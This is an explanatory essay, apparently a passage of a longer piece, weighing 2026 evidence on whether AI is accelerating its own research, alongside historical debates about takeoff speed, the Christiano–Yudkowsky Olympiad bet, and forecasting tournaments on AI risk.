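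A new training method can also speed up AI progress without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares how well different curves predict scores that the researchers had held back. Three of its four measures of AI ability show strong evidence of acceleration, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented reasoning models without help from AI, so the acceleration doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development.

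Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a better objection to the 80%. If AI lets researchers test ten ideas in the time they once needed for one, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips to run the tests. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to

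labour<sup>0.55</sup> × experiment compute<sup>0.45</sup>

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. AI labour would then account for 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%, which is less than half of the total. METR's point about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can spend more on experiments without making its main training runs larger.

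Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives that it used extra chips for experiments, but Anthropic may not have been able to act on those incentives fully, because it would have had to buy the chips or take them from training and paying customers. AI arguably deserves some of the credit for the extra experiments, since nobody would have run them if AI hadn't written the code. But in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips stays the same. A laboratory can move chips to experiments only until it has none left in other uses, so an acceleration that depended heavily on such moves would be hard to repeat.

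### Why a doubling may need a tenfold uplift

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence, thinks a doubling is much more significant than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra infers from the pace of progress how much faster the researchers must be working.

Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and training compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, which is three times as much as before. If algorithms had originally contributed two thirds of the progress, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

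Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally and that σ is 1, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. On these assumptions, making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, hiring and new chips roughly made up for the growing difficulty. When progress doubles its old pace, the difficulty also grows twice as fast, but the human workforce still grows at about its old rate. AI therefore has to provide more and more uplift to maintain that pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the uplift has reached about ten.

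Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. It differs from hiring ten times as many people, who would duplicate each other's work and spend much of their time in meetings. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt similarly defines a fourfold uplift as one where the company would be equally happy with its AI or with no AI and employees who did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. In the spring of 2026, he thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold uplift.

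The calculation is very sensitive to where it starts. The table assumes, as in the first example, that algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, and it leaves out Cotra's last step:

| Pace of progress compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
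| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

So the range METR wouldn't find surprising extends from AI as a useful assistant to an almost unrecognisable way of working. Tadepalli's objection also matters here, because if experiment compute grew in proportion to labour, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress would take only three times as much labour, not nine.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about twelve, which is close to her estimate of ten. But the staff figure comes from informal polls in which people voted with emoji reactions in the company's chat system, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra's calculation could also easily have given three or twenty-five, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

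If Cotra is right, the result gives both sides of the takeoff debate some support. A tenfold uplift that only doubles progress would show how strongly the compute bottleneck can limit it. Under the table's assumptions, even a hundredfold uplift would make algorithmic progress only ten times as fast and overall progress 5.5 times as fast. But at that speed, a decade of progress at the old pace would still take less than two years, if the growing difficulty of finding ideas didn't slow it down.

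The speed of takeoff depends largely on whether the pace of AI progress keeps rising. If it stays at twice the old rate, ten years of progress at the old rate will take five years, which is a slow takeoff. If the pace doubles again every year, the same progress will take about 2.2 years, and if it doubles every six months, about a year and a half. METR's comparison of the periods before and after October 2025 can't distinguish well between these cases. Cotra describes superintelligence within a year as the naive extrapolation, but that extrapolation assumes the acceleration compounds.

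*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the view that the loop of AI speeding up its own development is about to stall, though Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks. METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" there. So far AI has mostly sped people up, while models of a software intelligence explosion describe what happens when it replaces them.

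Anthropic's policy sets a warning threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where automation is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version of the company's risk report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, but the example shows how hard it would be to tell from public statements that a feedback loop had started.

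### Google DeepMind sees steady progress

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code by then, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

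Less than two months later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) defines this as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors.

The two statements may be compatible. As ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more effort to keep progress steady. AI could provide much of that extra effort, and so be a major factor in every new model without speeding up progress. This would be true only if staff and chips had grown too slowly to keep up the old pace without AI. Alternatively, things may have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, so the October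 report should probably count for more.

It is good evidence that having AI write most of the code doesn't automatically speed up progress. What it implies about Anthropic is less clear, because the two companies use different indices and one may have got more out of its AI than the other. Still, anyone who attributes Anthropic's acceleration mainly to a feedback loop available to any leading laboratory has to explain why Google DeepMind hadn't noticed one. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together fits both reports better than a general doubling would.

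### Are people discovering more?

If AI has made research much more productive, signs of it should appear outside the AI companies. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for them in public records, comparing 2026 with earlier years in computer security, mathematics and the optimisation of algorithms.

Security changed the most. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six security flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. For cURL, a program that transfers data, the number rose from nine in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. By one count, the number of flaws found rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers are known to have used rose only 10%.

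In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush saw some acceleration but found it hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, though anyone can now produce a paper quickly. On five established lists of open problems, they found three problems that people had solved with AI in 2026, and called this weak evidence.

Optimisation is the most relevant of the three to takeoff, because making algorithms more efficient is a large part of AI research. They looked at seven long-running series and found no clear acceleration. Stockfish, a chess program, had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and continued to improve at much the same rate. AI had made five recorded contributions to a competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress.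 The AI researcher Jerry Tworek took this to mean that people didn't need to worry just yet.

Cunningham and Rush call the result "somewhat of a puzzle", since other researchers had reported easy successes with AI on such problems. People may have spent far more on finding security flaws than on speeding up chess programs. AI laboratories may also be keeping their best algorithms secret, and Anthropic has deliberately limited how much its public models help with building frontier AI. These explanations are reasonable, but if they are right, outsiders would see little whether or not a fast loop had started, which makes it harder to test for one. The flat series are modest evidence against a strong general speed-up in algorithmic research as of August, but they don't rule out a speed-up inside a company with better models and many more chips.

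### A smooth index and sudden results

Some results from 2026 were so abrupt that they seem hard to reconcile with an index that is only climbing twice as fast as before. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one that testers had adapted for OpenAI's models.

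A steady rise in ability can produce a jump like this. Suppose a model begins with a 1% chance of solving a typical task, or odds of 1 to 99, and that steady improvement multiplies the odds by about 2.1 every month. Its score would then rise as follows (these are not actual monthly results):

| Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 16% | 29% | 46% | 64% | 79% |

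The model doesn't change in any special way in September. The test score changes little while nearly every task is too hard for the model, and again once nearly every task is easy. Epoch's index uses a curve of this general shape to put many tests on one scale, so scores on individual tests can rise sharply one after another while the index rises steadily.

Long tasks make the effect stronger. If a proof or a program needs 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 8% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 61%, and at 99.9% in 95%. Models that can notice and repair their mistakes do better than this, but the same calculation applies to the mistakes they can't repair.

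Progress in mathematics also jumped soon after Cunningham and Rush called the evidence weak. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four, so the new rate was sixteen times the record.

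This doesn't mean that AI became sixteen times better at mathematics in half a year. Famous problems are famous partly because they are just beyond what people can do, so many of them may need a similar level of ability. Once AI reached that level, it could work on all of them at once, whereas the number of excellent number theorists is limited. The rate may even fall once AI has solved the problems within its reach. These results are still strong evidence that AI can overtake the best researchers in a field with very little warning from earlier results in that field.

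Sudden results like these are therefore only weak evidence that progress has jumped, because gradual improvement would produce them too. But this also makes a smooth index less reassuring, since the ability to do AI research without people could arrive just as suddenly. In the illustration above, going from solving 10% of tasks to 90% takes about six months, and at twice the pace it would take three. A mediocre AI researcher would still come first, as Christiano predicted, but perhaps not for long enough to transform the economy before better ones replaced it.

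AI research, however, includes tasks of very different difficulty. If the differences are large enough, AI could take years to work through the tasks even if each one goes from impossible to easy within months. The rise in Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of research, from under 1% to 26% in six months, suggests that many of the tasks are close in difficulty. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly nearing full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that AI will master the remaining tasks about as readily as it did the earlier ones, which people who stress weak links doubt.

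## Did the leading debaters move as deep learning advanced?

Yudkowsky and Hanson began their debate in 2008, a few years before deep learning (training large neural networks on a lot of data) became the main way to build AI. Later results surprised people on both sides. Some of the leading debaters had written down what they expected or what would change their minds, so we can check whether their views then changed.

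### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a new version of its Go program. Earlier versions had learned partly from human experts' games, but AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. After three days it was better than any human, and it became the strongest version yet. It was also simpler, using one neural network instead of two.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He understood Hanson to argue that accumulated human knowledge would prevent rapid gains, yet AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go knowledge and played better without it. Hanson also expected AI for any particular task to need components from many companies, but one laboratory built AlphaGo Zero from a few simple parts. Go programs had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional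 to being far better than all of them in about two years, without self-improvement.

Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't seen this coming either. He had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did". He also anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world in which a program can generate its own practice data. He replied that humans had the same closed world and took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. If people now argued that the real world contains facts that even a very fast AI would be slow to learn, he wanted them to write down that assumption and watch for evidence against it.

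Hanson replied that the issue was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another simple tool with superhuman abilities, of the kind computer science had been producing for decades, such as programs that sort lists. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he thought managing the complexity was the hard part. He had never claimed that all the simple tools had been found, so he didn't think finding another was much evidence either way.

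He had taken a similar position after earlier progress in Go. In *How Different AGI Software*, on Overcoming Bias, he granted that a small team working in secret can sometimes make a big difference to one product, but repeated that such cases are rare.

Hanson was right that a program that only plays Go can't refute a claim about systems with broad abilities, but the result was still some evidence. If ability depends mostly on how much useful knowledge a system holds, as he had argued in 2008, a program without any human knowledge should be at a disadvantage. If the result was unlikely on both views but twice as likely on Yudkowsky's, someone who had given Yudkowsky's view a 20% chance should have raised that to about 33%.

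A commenter under Hanson's reply suggested a better test: whether AI systems would keep getting more capable over the long run without getting more complex. Language models have come close to passing it. Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's essay a few years later and noted that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both models used a simple, standard network and a lot of computing power, and they beat many specialised programs without extra training for the task.

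Language models supported Yudkowsky's claim about human knowledge less than AlphaGo Zero did. AlphaGo Zero learned without that knowledge, but language models get most of their ability from the enormous amount of text people have written. Several companies also have models of similar quality, as Hanson would have expected. The evidence therefore weakened Hanson's position on how much a simple design can do, but not on the value of accumulated knowledge or on whether rivals can keep up.

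Yudkowsky changed one important part of his view. In 2021 he said that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own had been, and that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a general system needs. He could now imagine more computing power alone, without recursive self-improvement, bringing a system to human level or somewhat above. That made it more plausible to him that AI could remain for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence. But this change also brought him closer to the gradualists, because self-improvement had been his main reason for expecting a jump in 2008.

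### Go programs and the atomic bomb

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano went through Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds. They continued the argument the following week in a discussion that they and Cotra later published. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating how big a jump AlphaGo had been, so he compared it with the earlier trend.

Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, and Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's best program was five or six years ahead of that trend. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones in hindsight because they made progress look smooth. Christiano pointed out that his graph of the trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, but he also redid the calculation in rating points. DeepMind rated its best program about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012.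 At the old rate of 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He lowered this to about ten years to account for extra hardware and for self-play exaggerating rating differences, and agreed that the result was "just a lot bigger than 5".

AI Impacts counts a jump of ten years or more as a substantial discontinuity, so Go was a borderline case even by Christiano's own estimate. The result didn't much change his view of takeoff, because very few people had been trying to build better Go programs and DeepMind put in far more engineering than anyone before it. He agreed that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI behaved like AlphaZero, but he didn't expect such a jump in a field as crowded as AI research.

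Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether AGI would be more like an innovation or an industry. He was thinking of a single invention, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane or the atomic bomb, while Christiano was thinking of semiconductors, cars and solar panels. Christiano argued that inventions start small and have become industries by the time they matter much. He considered the atomic bomb close to the limit of what was plausible, and even that took years and tens of billions of dollars in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

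Yudkowsky said GPT-3 had very few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", and compared it to a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations and is therefore almost worthless. Christiano thought the bigger problem was that GPT-3 was still very dumb. Later language models were smarter, and companies sold billions of dollars' worth of them even though they still made mistakes and often needed checking. Christiano seems to have been closer to the truth, which matters for takeoff because Yudkowsky's view relied on nearly finished AI having little economic effect.

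Yudkowsky also thought that AlphaGo should have embarrassed people who expected smooth progress. He recalled that superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts, had given it only a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. A reader found that forecasters on the site Good Judgment Open had put the chance at 65% the day before the first game, and that those on another site, Metaculus, had put it at 64%. Yudkowsky may have been thinking of some other forecast, but if these figures are representative, the match surprised forecasters much less than he remembered. Go programs may still have improved unusually quickly over the preceding two years.

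### Does AI revenue count against a fast takeoff?

By 2023 Christiano thought that people who expected a fast takeoff had been making an unacknowledged prediction about how much AI would earn before growth became explosive. On the slow view, general AI systems should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before that point, and on the fast view they should be earning less, but nobody had specified how much. He suggested a range from $10 million, for ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, just short of the slow view.

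That range covers six tenfold increases. If we spread the fast view's probability evenly over them, each has a one-in-six chance of containing the start of the takeoff. Christiano estimated that general deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, which is two tenfold increases above $10 million. On the fast view, there was a one-third chance that takeoff would have begun by then, and so a two-thirds chance of reaching $1 billion without it. On the slow view, reaching $1 billion was practically certain. Dividing 1 by two thirds gives a likelihood ratio of 3 to 2 in favour of slow takeoff.

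The ratio grows as revenue does. The last two columns give the probability of a fast takeoff for two people, one who began at 33% and one who began at 90%:

| Yearly revenue without a takeoff | Share of the range passed | Ratio favouring slow takeoff | Began at 33% | Began at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 | 25% | 86% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 20% | 82% |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 | 14% | 75% |
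| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 | 8% | 60% |

OpenAI alone was earning more than $10 billion a year by 2025. A reasonable rough figure for revenue from all such systems in late 2026 is $100 billion, though the total depends on what one counts. With that figure, Christiano's test now favours slow takeoff by 3 to 1, and even $30 billion would give 2.4 to 1.

On this test, nothing that happens before takeoff can support the fast view. Christiano accepted this and compared it to a disagreement about the end of the world. If Alice says the world will end on a certain date and Bob says it could end at any time before then, every day the world survives until that date counts against Bob. Christiano complained that advocates of fast takeoff weren't accepting that the evidence counted against them in the same way, and said Yudkowsky in particular had frustrated him.

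Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a sudden takeoff from a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, objected that Christiano was attributing to him a prediction he hadn't made. His theory was about future systems and didn't imply anything about how much current ones would earn. He compared it to the law of conservation of energy, which is no less valid for not predicting the half-life of tritium. He also doubted that anyone sensible would have expected AI revenue to level off below $1 billion, since translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry and tourists had been using bad machine translation since the 1990s.

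Christiano replied that a claim that takeoff will be fast implies that earlier systems won't transform the world first. If Byrnes was sure that revenue would pass $1 trillion but not $10 trillion, Christiano wanted to know what principle set the limit between those figures.

Each man had a point. If the fast view's range starts at $10 billion because everyone expected at least that much, revenue reaching $100 billion favours slow takeoff by only 3 to 2. If an advocate of fast takeoff had expected revenue to end up between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, today's figure is no evidence either way. Christiano was willing to raise the top of his original range to $100 trillion, which lowers the odds at $100 billion from 3-to-1 to about 2.3-to-1. So AI revenue is somewhere between no evidence and 3-to-1 evidence for a slow takeoff, depending on what the fast side predicted, which it mostly didn't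 write down.

Christiano said his probability that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world had risen from 25% to 50%. Byrnes said that anyone surprised by language models, himself included, had to update their views. After spending much of a week thinking about where the models might stop improving, he still expected them to mainly assist smart people, because he didn't think they could keep inventing new concepts and correcting their own mistakes for long without going astray. He added that he could be totally wrong.

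In 2025 Byrnes was still defending the idea of a sudden takeoff, in which a small team finds a new kind of AI that quickly goes from unimpressive to superintelligent. He said most AI safety researchers saw this as somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". He thought they disagreed with him because they expected language models to lead to superintelligence and he didn't.

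One commenter gave about a 3% chance to an extreme version of this, in which a team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks. The commenter didn't think events had falsified it. By the commenter's reckoning, the massive investment in AI so far was about 2-to-1 evidence for slow takeoff, because slow takeoff had predicted it and the sudden view had predicted nothing in particular. That would lower someone's confidence in a sudden takeoff only from 95% to 90%.

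The commenter also questioned Byrnes's explanation. They expected a slower takeoff mainly because they thought that computing power drives progress and that bad versions of a technology arrive before good ones, and they thought both would also be true of a new kind of AI. They still gave a 10% chance that, before AI could fully automate AI research, a single advance would produce a jump worth at least two years of progress.

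The mathematical results of 2026 seem to be stronger evidence against Byrnes's view than revenue or investment. In 2023 he expected language models to level off as assistants, and it is hard to see how such an assistant could help solve so many famous open problems in a few months. But he also expected future systems to combine language models with other components, and such systems might still lead to a sudden jump.

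Revenue is much weaker evidence about the kind of fast takeoff that most people now argue about. Someone who expects a software intelligence explosion inside a large AI company also expects that company to have earned a lot of money first, so the revenue seen so far is about as likely on that view as on Christiano's. The test between them is still to come. Revenue would take just over four years to grow another hundredfold, from $100 billion to $10 trillion, even if it tripled every year. If a company fully automated its research well before then, and its models immediately began to improve much faster, that would be strong evidence against Christiano's version of a slow takeoff.

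### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky offered several predictions that he thought were more likely to come true if Christiano was right, including that the economy would double over a four-year period at some point before the world ended and that somebody would spend $10 trillion training one AI model. Christiano didn't expect the $10 trillion model until after the main danger from AI had passed. He was happy to bet on growth, but Yudkowsky could have won that bet only when the end of the world was already close.

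Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found that they disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest that gives school students nine hours over two days to solve six hard problems. In February 2022, Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in at least one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, counting only AIs built before the contest in question. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or higher. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

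Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility, not money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have assigned that outcome twice the probability Christiano did, a difference forecasters call one bit. If no AI did, Christiano would have assigned that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, giving Christiano an advantage of only about an eighth of a bit. Christiano first wrote that, after a gold medal, someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much. When a commenter objected that neither of them had thought very hard about the question, Christiano agreed that his claim was too strong as a general rule.

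He also wrote down in advance how his views would change. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. The second change implies that he thought a gold medal was 2.3 times as likely if takeoff would be fast as if it would be slow. A silver or bronze medal wouldn't change his views in this way.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points on International Math Olympiad problems, which is silver level, though they took longer than the contest allows. Before the July 2025 contest, someone who was evidently Christiano commented on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold prediction market on the bet. He set out exactly when he would concede, and said that public progress in AI mathematics since the bet had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

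Google DeepMind and OpenAI then both scored 35 points, the minimum for gold, by solving the first five problems. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), both companies used language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English. In July 2021 the median forecast for an AI gold medal was 2043, and even in July 2024 it was 2026. Neither model solved the sixth and hardest problem, which is consistent with Christiano's forecast of a 4% chance that an AI would.

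According to a comment under the original bet, Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve in Yudkowsky's favor. Neither man seems to have said publicly how the result affected his view of takeoff, or whether Christiano's 30% became 50%. The forecast Christiano published in November 2026 is a better guide to his current view.

A gold medal can come early because progress jumped or because steady progress was faster than expected, and the bet didn't distinguish between the two. Christiano pointed out beforehand that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on AI for proving theorems. There was also almost no trend to extrapolate, and the subject had little economic importance. One commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would have given an early gold medal an even higher probability than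 Yudkowsky did. If so, the result favoured many people who had no particular belief in a sudden takeoff.

AI's progress to the Olympiad medal looks fairly gradual. Its score rose from 28 points to 35 in a year. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that earlier models already had much of the necessary ability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before the contest, solved one problem when allowed four attempts and came close on two others. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's system, described a series of tests that take top human contestants about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes per problem, with the Olympiad as the latest step.

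Christiano planned to raise his probability of a fast takeoff by so much because he thought a gold medal would show that engineering effort and social facts limit takeoff more than the slow pace of scaling does. The result supports this only in part. OpenAI's researchers credited a small team and a research idea that few people had believed in, which is close to how Yudkowsky expects breakthroughs to happen. But Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, using a somewhat different method. If one company's unpopular idea had put it far ahead, its main rival wouldn't have tied with it. The result seems to justify a large change in how soon Christiano expects powerful AI, but a smaller change in his view of takeoff than he had planned.

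### What would change Narayanan's mind?

In a 2025 dialogue with Narayanan, Cotra described possible events and asked whether each would change his mind. He said that slow takeoff was central to his thinking.

In the most relevant example, Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine seeing exactly how those companies used AI internally, and finding that they were rapidly deferring to AI systems across very broad areas. The systems would be working at the level of team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving significant amounts of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

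By late 2026 some of this had happened. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development led by Claude grew very quickly between February and August. But Claude did that work under human supervision, and the estimate covers only research and development. At Google, people were still involved in most code changes. No public measurements show AI systems controlling purchasing or large sums of money at these companies. Narayanan could therefore reasonably say his condition hasn't been met, although that would be much harder to say in a year if Claude's share of research kept growing at the same rate.

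He has moved a little. In 2026 he accepted that recursive self-improvement could be where his framework stops applying. He had already named other observations that would change his mind. If a small team could build an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, he would find that "super convincing", even if the agent was too slow and expensive to sell. A general personal assistant that worked well straight away in 2025 or 2026 would also shift his view a lot, because it would mean developers had overcome half a dozen obstacles in a year or two. He would also be impressed if a company developed any real-world AI skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint, almost entirely in a laboratory.

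These are good tests of Narayanan's view that AI has to learn through real use, but they are less useful for detecting a fast takeoff. Cotra worried that companies would focus on using AI for AI research and put off building a great assistant, because building one would be much easier after an explosion in capabilities. In that case, the assistant might not appear until the takeoff was nearly over. Narayanan thought this unlikely but called it a fair concern, and said he would support transparency rules that let outsiders know if it was happening.

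## What happened when opposing sides were paid to argue it out?

Narayanan, Cotra, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in public with opponents they had chosen themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute took a more systematic approach, twice recruiting people who disagreed about AI, paying them to argue, and comparing their forecasts before and after.

Both studies were about whether AI will kill or permanently cripple humanity, and takeoff speed is only one part of that question. Christiano expects a slow takeoff and still takes the danger seriously, while someone else might expect a fast takeoff that goes well. So the studies are mostly indirect evidence about the takeoff dispute, though a few questions in the second study were about takeoff itself.

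### The 2022 tournament

The first study was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or on other dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Each superforecaster group then merged with an expert group, and everyone debated and forecast again.

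The organisers couldn't reward people for correctly predicting human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the prize. To get participants to take the long-range questions seriously, they instead offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and accurately predicting what other participants would forecast. The bonuses gave participants a good reason to learn how the other side thinks, but didn't reward them for adopting its view.

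Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. To move from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to 1, and four months of debate didn't provide it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

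Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by the result. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everybody else was.

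The first finding has a more charitable explanation. Someone who expects a fast takeoff may expect AI to look fairly ordinary until shortly before it, and would therefore make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. The second finding is harder to explain this way, and may mean that people who worry about AI mostly talk to each other.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, reading hastily written notes, and never getting to know a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. Another said that a comment thread had never changed his mind, and that he had wanted to set up calls instead. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments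 about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, with a dozen other questions to consider, wasn't long enough to absorb them.

### Eight weeks on one question

By the time Alexander wrote this, the institute had run a second study that tested his explanation. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people for eight weeks to discuss only AI. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended some of the concerned participants.

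The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended sessions where they could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Both had to summarise the other's view and look for the points their disagreement depended on.

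Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse so deep that, for a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Their forecasts changed as follows:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
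| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The two groups were still very far apart: the odds implied by the concerned group's median were 333 times those implied by the sceptics' median at the start, and 208 times at the end. It isn't clear that the sceptics moved towards the concerned group, because their median rose while their mean fell. With eleven sceptics, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, so its rise from 0.10% to 0.12% means very little.

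The arguments may not have caused much of this movement either. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously. Only one of the six clearly cited something factual, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. GPT-4 came out just before the study began, and the public reaction to it grew while the participants debated. The study had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news without debating, so we can't tell how far the forecasts would have moved anyway.

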